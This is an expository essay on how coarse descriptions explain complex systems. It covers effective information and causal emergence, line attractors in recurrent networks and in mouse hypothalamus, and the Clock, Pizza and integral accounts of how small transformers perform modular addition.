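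Some familiar systems do pass, such as a model of a gas in two connected chambers. Each step of the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with some fixed probability q. The number of molecules on the left is closed, because the chance that the left chamber loses one depends only on that number. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the chance is 0.75q, whichever 30 they are.

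A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in the brain, is closer to the computations that concern interpretability researchers. It stores patterns in the connections between its neurons, so no neuron holds a memory. Rosas and colleagues describe its state by its overlap with each stored pattern, which is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and near 0 for an unrelated pattern. The input to neuron j is

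input_j = (pattern 1 at j) × (overlap 1) + (pattern 2 at j) × (overlap 2) + …

With a thousand neurons and five patterns, five overlaps are enough to calculate the probability of every neuron's next state. But each overlap measures activity along one direction in activation space and adds its own term to the input, so a defender of separability can reasonably count the overlaps as parts, which would make the network distributed but not holistic. The designer also chose the patterns, so the coarse variables were known from the start, whereas a researcher studying a trained network has to find them.

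Closed descriptions are rare, and Rosas and colleagues call lumpability "the exception and not the rule". They also admit that their optimal predictors are hard to estimate from data on large systems. Even their proof that the energy of a magnet is closed assumes that swapping any two atoms leaves the energy unchanged, which is false if only neighbours interact. Most coarse descriptions that are useful will be only nearly closed. One can measure how much predictive information they lose, but the acceptable loss depends on what the description is for.

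### Causal emergence and the choice of groups

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues make a bolder claim, which they call causal emergence. As Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, recount it, a coarse description can have stronger causal connections than the detailed one beneath it. The measure of strength is effective information. An experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and asks how many bits the next state reveals about the one chosen:

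effective information = entropy of the average row − average entropy of the rows

Here a row is the list of probabilities for the next state, and its entropy measures in bits how uncertain that state is. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, while state 4 always leads to itself. The effective information of the detailed chain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.585, or about 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states, each of the two remaining states always leads to itself, and effective information rises to 1 bit.

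The result depends heavily on the grouping. If we merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and treat the states within each group as equally likely, effective information falls to about 0.08 bits. Effective information also differs from closure. In the first three-state chain above, merging B and C is exact, but it lowers effective information from 0.29 to 0.19 bits.

A natural answer is to search for the grouping with the highest score, but the number of groupings grows extremely fast with the number of states. Zhang and Liu also object that existing searches fix in advance how detailed states map onto coarse ones, without a reason to prefer that mapping. They want to rule out trivial groupings too, such as one that puts every state in the same group, so they train a neural network to find an informative coarse description from which one can approximately recover the detailed states. Requiring this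 recovery is sensible for some purposes, but it would exclude the density of a fluid, since nobody can work out the positions of the molecules from it.

Another difficulty would remain even with a better search. In the four-state example, the experimenter sets state 4 a quarter of the time in the detailed chain but half the time in the merged one. If they also set it half the time in the detailed chain, and divide the other half equally among states 1, 2 and 3, that chain scores exactly 1 bit too. So the gain comes from changing how often the experimenter sets each state, while the causal connections stay the same. Merging the three states is still useful, because which of them the system is in doesn't affect what happens next.

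Everything in this section requires at most weak emergence, in which a property follows from the details of a system but deriving it from them is impractical without something like a full simulation. A strongly emergent property would not follow from the details even in principle, so nature would need extra laws for the whole. The two-state chain's probabilities follow from those of the three-state chain, and renormalisation derives exponents from local interactions. When Rosas and colleagues write that a closed process in a sense causes itself, they mean that one can predict and control it at its own level. Their coarse states are functions of the detailed ones, and their coarse dynamics follow from the detailed dynamics. Someone can therefore reject strong emergence and still accept that the best explanation of a system leaves out most of what is happening in it.

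### Laws of this kind for neural networks

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar physics of neural networks. Their "learning mechanics" would predict aggregate quantities from first principles and ignore most individual weights. Some candidate laws already exist. Within a family of networks, the error on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used. In ordinary gradient descent on the full training set, the largest curvature of the error around the current weights typically rises until it is close to 2 divided by the step size, and then stays there.

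Simon and colleagues also see signs of universality. Image generators with quite different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, and the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models improve. They compare this with the way details stop mattering under renormalisation, but note that how much the representations agree depends on the similarity measure used.

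The comparison with fluids is still mostly a hope, because physicists can calculate β but no theory reliably predicts the exponents in the laws for network error across realistic settings. Many theorists suspect that large networks approximate infinitely wide or deep ones, which are easier to analyse. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet stated this hypothesis precisely, let alone proved it, and they expect a theory of complete language models to take considerable time.

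Even a finished theory of this type might explain little about any single trained model. Two language models can have the same average error but get different questions wrong, and a law for the average can't be used to predict which ones. A universal law omits faults peculiar to one model. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they look to mechanistic interpretability for those. The existing laws also don't show that a trained network has a few coarse variables, like the overlaps in a Hopfield network, that are enough to predict what it will do next.

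## Recurrent networks that weigh evidence: explanation by dynamics

In some small recurrent networks, a few coarse variables predict most of what happens next. Such a network updates its state by the same rule at every step, so researchers can study it as a dynamical system, as Haken, Kelso and Bunz studied finger movements. They had to guess their equation from behaviour. A trained network's weights give the exact rule, but that rule acts on hundreds of numbers at once, and the task is to find a simpler law inside it. Some of the clearest results come from networks that weigh evidence by adding up many small hints before giving an answer.

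### Finding where the state stands still

Let F(x) be the velocity of the state x, meaning how fast and in which direction the rule moves it. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, suggested looking first for states that barely move. They define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is zero where the state stands still and small where it moves slowly. A computer then adjusts x little by little to reduce q, beginning from many different states that the network visits during its task.

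A state with q = 0 is a fixed point. Running the network and waiting would find only the stable fixed points, which are attractors. The search also finds saddles, which draw the state in from most directions and push it away along one or a few. A saddle can lie on the border between two attractors and so help determine which one the state reaches.

Close to a fixed point the rule is almost linear, so the velocity is roughly a constant matrix times the displacement from that point. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the rates at which different patterns of displacement grow or shrink. The calculation of when the fingers leave anti-phase used the same method with a single variable, and the eigenvalue was a − 4b.

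Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to store three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on any of three inputs sets the matching output, which must hold that value until the next pulse on the same input. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check what the saddles do, they varied the strength of a pulse that normally flips one bit. Stronger pulses brought the network's state closer to a saddle, until one was strong enough to flip the bit. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

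### A line of states that keeps a running total

Separate attractors can store separate memories, but a running total needs a range of values. Two units are enough to hold one:

a_new = 0.75a + 0.25b + input

b_new = 0.25a + 0.75b

Without input, the sum a + b never changes, while the difference a − b halves at every step. The weight matrix therefore has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. (The weights give the next state, not the velocity, so an eigenvalue of 1 means no change.) Every state with a = b is a fixed point. These states form a line, which is called a line attractor because any state off the line converges to it.

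Suppose each favourable hint adds 2 to unit a and each unfavourable hint subtracts 2. After one favourable hint, the state goes from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), then (1.25, 0.75), and settles at (1, 1). Another favourable hint takes it to (2, 2), and an unfavourable one takes it back to (1, 1). The position along the line is the number of favourable hints minus unfavourable ones. Someone recording only unit a would see it jump at each hint and then lose half the jump, which doesn't look like a running total.

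The account also predicts what happens if we interfere with the state. If we push it from (2, 2) to (3, 1), it returns to (2, 2), but if we push it to (3, 3), it stays there, as if one more favourable hint had arrived.

If the eigenvalue λ is slightly below 1, the total decays, shrinking to about 37% of its initial value in 1/|ln λ| steps. That is about 100 steps for λ = 0.99 but under 10 for λ = 0.9, so a network that must retain the total for a long time needs quite precise weights.

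### Judging colour or motion

The best-known use of this idea is in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two monkeys watched a cloud of coloured, moving dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main colour or the main direction of motion, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters varied the strength of the colour and motion signals at random from trial to trial. The monkeys mostly followed the relevant signal and ignored the other, and the experimenters wanted to know how the monkeys' brains did this.

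Single cells in the prefrontal cortex were little help, because most responded to a mixture of choice, context, colour and motion. Mante and colleagues had about 1,400 recordings across the monkeys, most of them made in separate sessions. They combined each monkey's recordings into an average population response, then found a direction in activation space for each of the four variables.

Activity moved gradually along the choice direction while the dots were visible, as a running total should. Motion and colour also moved it along separate directions of their own, about as strongly when the monkey was ignoring them. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further than moderate relevant motion did, yet had almost no effect on the choice. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that the brain filters out irrelevant signals before they reach the prefrontal cortex. The directions for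 motion and choice also stayed much the same in both contexts, which counts against the idea that the brain selects an input by turning it towards the choice direction. In one monkey, though, the colour signal resembled a choice signal, so early filtering could not be ruled out in that animal.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task without specifying how it should select the right input. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings. Fixed-point analysis revealed two line attractors, one for each context, and a rule that determines which input moves the network's state along them.

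We can see how the rule works by changing the two-unit example. Let motion enter at unit a and colour at unit b, and use these weights:

| Context | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Judge motion | a_new = a | b_new = 0.5a + 0.5b |
| Judge colour | a_new = 0.5a + 0.5b | b_new = b |

In both contexts the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 and the line attractor is a = b. A pulse of motion first moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in either context. In the motion context, b then rises to match a and the state settles at (1, 1). In the colour context, a falls back to match b and the state returns to (0, 0). A pulse of colour first moves the state to (0, 1), and the state then settles at (1, 1) in the colour context and returns to (0, 0) in the motion context. The network keeps the state's component along one direction, which is (1, 0) in the motion context and (0, 1) in the colour context. Mante and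 colleagues call this direction the selection vector. Their network uses the same weights in both contexts. The context input moves the state to another region of activation space, where the units respond differently and the weights therefore have a different effect.

They tested this by starting the network at a fixed point, giving it a brief pulse of motion or colour, and watching it settle. The linear account predicted the path well. The selection rule held even in a variant trained without noise on easy examples, which had a saddle where the original had a line of fixed points. But they made all these interventions on the network. The evidence for the monkeys is that their recordings resemble the network's activity. The resemblance is imperfect, because in the monkeys, but not in the network, the sideways push from the inputs faded before the dots disappeared.

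### Counting good and bad words

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) examined recurrent networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, single units looked hard to interpret, but two or three directions captured about 90% of the variation in the network's state. The network's fixed points lay along a curve. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, words like "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

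The slowest pattern of activity decayed with a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two with time constants of about 100. By the end of an average review, about 175 words long, the slowest pattern retains roughly 84% of the first word's effect on it, and the next two retain about 17%. In effect the network keeps a tally of good and bad words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in nearly all the networks they trained, across four designs and three collections of reviews.

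The tally summarizes the network well but cannot replace it. A linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10%. These errors built up over a whole review, so the approximation classified reviews much less accurately than the original network. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the network, so a linear rule can do most of the task, even though the one derived from this network's weights could not.

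A tally also ignores the order of words, so it gets "not bad" wrong. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) shows how a network handles such phrases. A word like "not" or "extremely" pushes the state off the line instead of along it, and there the network responds differently to the next words. The effect ends when the state returns to the line, within five to ten words. These excursions lie almost entirely in one plane, which the main directions of activity did not capture. When the researchers removed the state's component in that plane at every step, the network no longer adjusted for context but still added up good and bad words.

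They also built simple models that mimic the mechanism. The simplest gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Others also let some words modify those that follow, or give extra emphasis to the beginning and end of a review, as the network does. The table shows the share of reviews that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tally of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
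| Tally with emphasis on beginning and end | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| Tally with modifying words | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| Tally with both | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| Best recurrent network | 95.84% | 91.59% |

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report that the full model closes about 90% of the gap between the plain tally and the best network on Yelp reviews, but only about 60% on film reviews. Even where their accuracy is similar, the model and the network may make different mistakes. The researchers trained the model's weights on the reviews instead of extracting them from the network, so the model's success is better evidence that the mechanism is sufficient for the task than that it fully describes this network. The model is also not very short, since it needs several weights for each word in the vocabulary.

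The same approach extends to more than two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes networks that sort text into N classes by moving the state around a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. N − 1 dimensions are enough because only the differences between the running totals matter. It is less clear how to apply the method to transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer uses a record of all the earlier text, which grows with each word, so it has no state of fixed size that could come to rest. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo left networks of this kind to future work.

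### Pushing mouse neurons along the line

A line attractor found in brain recordings might only summarize the data. A slowly changing input from elsewhere could also make activity rise and persist, even if the recorded cells store nothing. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters have to perturb the cells directly, as we did with the two-unit network.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, did this in mice. Earlier work had found activity resembling a line attractor in part of the hypothalamus while male mice fought, and the position along the line seemed to track how aggressive they were. A mouse cannot fight during the laser experiments because the equipment requires its head to be still. But the same activity appears when a mouse watches others fight, so the experimenters recorded the activity of watching mice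 and fitted a dynamical model to it. The model had a slow dimension along the supposed line and a faster one at right angles to it.

They then removed the fighting mice and used the laser to activate five cells at a time. Each pulse to the cells that contributed most to the slow dimension left the activity higher than before, until it levelled off after the third. Pulses to the fast cells moved the activity off the line, but it soon returned to about where it had been. If the experimenters had first moved it along the line, it returned to the new position. Activating cells that belonged to neither dimension did not move the activity along either. The model, fitted to data from mice watching a fight, had therefore predicted the effects of stimulation that was not in those data.

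Vinograd and colleagues also have evidence that the cells jointly hold the total. Slow cells that the laser had not targeted accumulated activity too, and when the experimenters activated single cells, the effects spread mainly to other slow cells. In the eight mice, the strength of the connections among slow cells accounted for 87% of the variation in how long activity on the line lasted. These findings make it unlikely that the slow cells merely pass on a signal from elsewhere. They also help a mechanist, because the attractor depends on an identifiable group of cells, and the connections among them help to explain why it lasts.

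The meaning of the position on the line is less certain. Stimulation did not visibly change the behaviour of the restrained mice, so the experiment shows that these cells can store a value but not that the value makes a mouse more aggressive. The link to aggression rests on correlations from earlier work. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar line in female mice, where the position rises with receptivity to mating and the line appears and disappears with the oestrus cycle.

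### Different dynamics and hidden circuits

Nobody has done a comparable experiment in the study of monkeys judging dots, and its recordings fit more than one explanation. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found that two kinds of linear model fitted the prefrontal responses equally well. In one, the context changes how the cells act on one another, as in the network of Mante and colleagues, while in the other it slightly changes the inputs.

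A slight change in the input can be enough because the network keeps only the input's component along the selection vector. Suppose our two units always follow the rule for judging motion, so that b moves towards a. An input of (1, 5) then settles at (1, 1), while an input of (0, 5) decays to (0, 0). The second input is only 2% weaker than the first and differs from it by 11 degrees, but the network integrates only the first. So inputs that look nearly the same in both contexts, as Mante and colleagues observed, don't show that selection happens through the recurrent connections.

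Averages can also mislead because individuals may do the same task in different ways. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors include Mante and Sussillo, address this in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* notes that rats with similar scores on context-dependent tasks can use different strategies, and that most studies treat these differences as noise. An average over several animals might then describe none of them. Mante and colleagues did analyse their two monkeys separately, and the odd colour signal in one may reflect such a difference. The account is incomplete even for a single animal. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that activity first accumulates roughly linearly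 and then begins to rotate.

These objections weaken the method's use on averaged recordings more than the method itself. Researchers can calculate each artificial network's fixed points from its weights, but for a brain they need an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. For the monkeys, an experimenter could send the same artificial pulse straight into the prefrontal cortex in both contexts. If the recurrent connections do the selecting, the pulse should have a lasting effect in one context and fade in the other. If the context only changes the inputs before they reach the prefrontal cortex, the pulse should have the same effect in both.

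Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, argue that methods that look for correlations between activity and task variables don't reveal how the connections produce that activity and drive behaviour. They instead fit a small circuit in which the task variables act on one another. In recurrent networks trained on a context-dependent decision task, they found that the representation of context inhibits responses to the irrelevant input. They then used the small circuit to choose patterns of changes to the large networks' connections, and behaviour changed as the circuit predicted.

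A defender of separability can cite this circuit as strong evidence, because its variables, though spread over many units, each have a role and specific effects on the others. The flow in activation space was also an arrangement of parts. A dynamicist can reply that the small circuit has fixed points and a selection vector too, just as our two units are both a line attractor and a circuit in which one unit follows the other. The real disagreement is about what happens to the irrelevant input. In the network of Mante and colleagues, it arrives at full strength and its effect then fades, whereas in Langdon and Engel's networks the context suppresses the response to it. Both may be right about the networks they examined, since training can produce different solutions to the same task.

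## Modular addition: explanation by a short algorithm

Small networks trained on modular addition are good for comparing different solutions to the same task. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen, a delayed improvement called grokking. Memorisation can't explain its accuracy on unseen pairs, so the network must have learned some rule.

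We can't find the rule by examining single units. The activation of one unit in the network's middle layer follows a wave that completes 42 cycles as an input goes from 0 to 112. Each increase of 1 in the input advances the wave by 134 degrees, so the activations for neighbouring numbers look unrelated. If we instead list the numbers in steps of 35, wrapping around at 113 (0, 35, 70, 105, 27 and so on), the activations form one smooth wave, because 35 × 42 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 113. But we still can't tell from this wave what the unit contributes to the answer.

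### Adding by turning

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores this position as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa). It then combines the positions of a and b by the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

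The result is the point at the angle w(a + b). A full turn brings a point back to where it was, so the network gets the remainder without dividing. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all the circles, and picks the candidate with the highest score. For the right answer, every cosine in the sum is 1.

We can work this through with 7 in place of 113, and with a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. On the circle with k = 1, each step is 51.4 degrees, which puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after we remove a full turn, and that is where 2 sits. On the circle with k = 2, each step is 102.9 degrees and the total comes to 205.7, which is again the position of 2. The candidates score as follows:

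| Candidate c | Circle k = 1 | Circle k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One circle is enough to choose 2, but the second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Having several circles matters much more in the real network, where each circle holds 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

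### Removing and keeping frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The network's encoding of its inputs contained six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later stages made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. Five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, account for 95% of the variation in these scores.

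When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%. They also tested the middle layer, where, according to the algorithm, only ten directions should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only the activity along those directions halved the error, while removing that activity made the network do worse than random guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, and responded to the same removals in the same way.

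The network improves when one deletes what the explanation leaves out. Its error was tiny to begin with, so the deleted residue was probably just noise. The algorithm also helped explain a jump in performance during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage if it used only its final frequencies, and found that this began to improve well before the jump. The circles formed gradually while the memorised answers were still there, and the jump came as training removed those answers.

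### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can use the same circles in more than one way. They compared two kinds of small transformer, using 59 as the fixed number. A transformer's attention step combines information from different positions in the input, usually with weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues left this step unchanged in one kind of network and fixed the weights in the other so that a and b always counted equally.

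Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary network adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this the Clock algorithm. Adding the angles requires multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do because its weights depend on the input. A network with fixed attention cannot multiply them this way. It averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle, a procedure they called the Pizza algorithm.

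For a = 3 and b = 6 in the small example, the midpoint lies at 231.4 degrees, 0.22 from the centre. For a = 1 and b = 1, which should also give 2, it lies on the circle itself at 51.4 degrees. These two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, like all midpoints for pairs with the answer 2. Doubling either angle gives 102.9 degrees (after removing a full turn), the position of 2. The network therefore needs only a step that doubles the angle, and it can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication. The scores on each circle are

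Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite on the circle, so all the candidates then get nearly the same score. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time and found that, as this predicts, the accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to zero for particular values of a − b, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With more circles, a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on the others.

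They also propose two measures for telling the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares a score's response to a small change in the point for a with its response to a small change in the point for b. In the Pizza algorithm the responses are identical, because only the midpoint matters. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low for Pizza because the right answer's score depends heavily on a − b.

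| Measure | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Both networks do the task, so Zhong and colleagues could not tell from the answers alone which algorithm each one uses. They had to look at the scores and the internal states. They also found networks that run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others whose numbers don't lie on circles.

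### Attempts to unify the two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers that share no factors. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

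A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, but McCracken and colleagues show that a unit of a given frequency still responds to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. They call this group an approximate coset. Each frequency gives more weight to a different group of candidate answers, and the correct answer is the one that gets more weight from every frequency.

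This account predicts that a network needs few frequencies even for large numbers. By the theorem, if the fixed number is 113, six randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of all others by a fifth of the maximum score. For 1,130, nine are enough. In the experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the fixed number. When that number was 66, networks also tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly, as expected if they do something like what the theorem describes.

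But this unification leaves the mechanism open. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits, though very different, could both compute their algorithm's features. They compare the algorithm to a general search method that programmers can implement with different data structures.

A later paper with some of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are equivalent. The researchers took all the middle-layer units with the same frequency and examined the shape that their inputs form over all pairs (a, b). A Clock network should produce a circle, because only a + b matters once the angles have been added, and a Pizza network should produce a filled disc. They found the disc in both trained networks they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues, with over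 99% of the variation in its two dimensions. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is good evidence that the network labelled Clock still carries information about a − b when it reaches the middle layer. It doesn't explain why Zhong and colleagues' measures gave such different results for the two networks. One possible reason is that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at what enters the middle layer, while the measures concern the network's final scores. There is also a conflict with Nanda and colleagues, who found that two of the four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) in their network multiply waves together. They also described the middle-layer units with products of waves, whereas McCracken and colleagues needed only sums in the first layer. Some of that difference may arise because Nanda and colleagues fitted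 the units' activations, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to the units. The units turn negative inputs into zero, and doing this to a wave adds further waves, including one at twice the frequency.

Researchers agree that the networks usually combine waves of a few frequencies, but they disagree about how a typical network gets from two points on a circle to their sum.

### Hundreds of units as one integral

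An explanation by parts is most likely to fail at the middle layer. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the layer and what comes out, but not how its 512 units turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that the layer doubles the angle, but this doesn't show how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the units double the angle in networks with fixed attention.

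They found that almost every unit has one main frequency. Within each frequency, each unit has its own phase φ, which is an angle, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. A unit's activation is proportional to

max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))

and it adds to the score of candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. The midpoint's distance from the centre also multiplies every unit's activation, but it affects all candidates equally, so we can leave it out here.

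The total for candidate c is therefore a sum of many products, one per unit. Yip and colleagues treat each product as the height of a thin rectangle at position φ, and derive its width from the size of the unit's weights. Adding up the areas of thin rectangles is the standard way to approximate the area under a curve. With more and more units, the sum would approach

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

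where φ goes once around the circle. To see why, let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ and D = w(a + b − c). The curve becomes max(0, cos θ) × cos(2θ − D), and the second factor equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine part cancels over the full circle. What remains is cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over the half of the circle where cos θ is positive, and that integral is ⅔.

As few as eight evenly spaced units come close. Four of the eight are active when the fixed number is 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1. The table shows their rounded contributions to the three best candidates.

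| Candidate | φ = 45° | φ = 90° | φ = 135° | φ = 180° | Total | Exact integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.07 | −0.38 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.76 | −0.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.55 | 0.34 | −0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The right answer, 2, gets the highest total score, but the unit at 90 degrees gives 3 a higher score than 2, and the unit at 180 degrees lowers the score for 2 and raises it for 1. Someone who studied these units one at a time would have trouble saying what either is for.

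Yip and colleagues then calculated, without trying any inputs, how far the rectangles' total area could be from the true area. They split each activation, max(0, x), into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part adds nothing to the integral and is simple enough to handle separately. For the |x|/2 part, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φ. Adding this up over all the rectangles, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, gives one bound that holds for every input.

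For the four frequencies of their main network, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral. A bound of 100% would be useless, because assuming that the integral is zero would do as well. They measured the actual errors by brute force and found that they were only 3% to 5%. They say the gap arises because they don't fully understand how errors in neighbouring parts of the curve cancel.

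Checking the layer by brute force means running all 3,481 pairs through it, which takes about 228 million multiplications with 512 units and 128 numbers entering the layer. Yip and colleagues aimed for a bound that needs a number of operations proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which here is about 69,000, ignoring constant factors. They treat a bound that takes so little computation as a measure of understanding, since a person can't get one without knowing something about how the layer works.

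The finding extends to other networks, though not to all of them. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starts, every unit had the same main frequency in its input as in its output. In those 100 networks, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies.

The integral implies Pizza scores, but the Clock formula fitted the main network's actual scores better, accounting for 98% of their variation against 86% for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker wave in most units, at twice the main frequency, which the integral had at first left out. This wave raises the score of the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite each other, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weak. The form of the final scores therefore does not reliably show which algorithm a network uses.

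A defender of separability can still count each group of units that share a frequency as a part. One can state a group's output and remove it, as Nanda and colleagues did with frequencies in the scores. Within a group, the units are more like the molecules of a fluid near its critical point. They all follow one rule and differ only in phase, and what matters is that the phases cover the circle. One can write down a single unit's formula, but it explains the answer only as part of the sum. The layer is distributed in the strongest sense so far, but it isn't holistic, because a short description covers all the units.

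### The advantage of known mathematics

The algorithm doesn't explain why one network settles on frequencies 14 and 35 and another on 40 and 44. McCracken and colleagues don't know how many units each frequency needs, or why networks that learn their own encoding of the inputs use only a handful of frequencies while simpler networks, with a single hidden layer and a fixed encoding, use every possible one.

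Researchers needed years to get this far with networks that only do modular addition, even with unusual advantages. They could check every possible input, and they already knew the right mathematics, since mathematicians have long used waves to study addition on a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to this task. They do carry over to some variants. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. McCracken and colleagues recount that, for permutations, one group extended the idea of adding angles to a more general algorithm, but another group then found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions.

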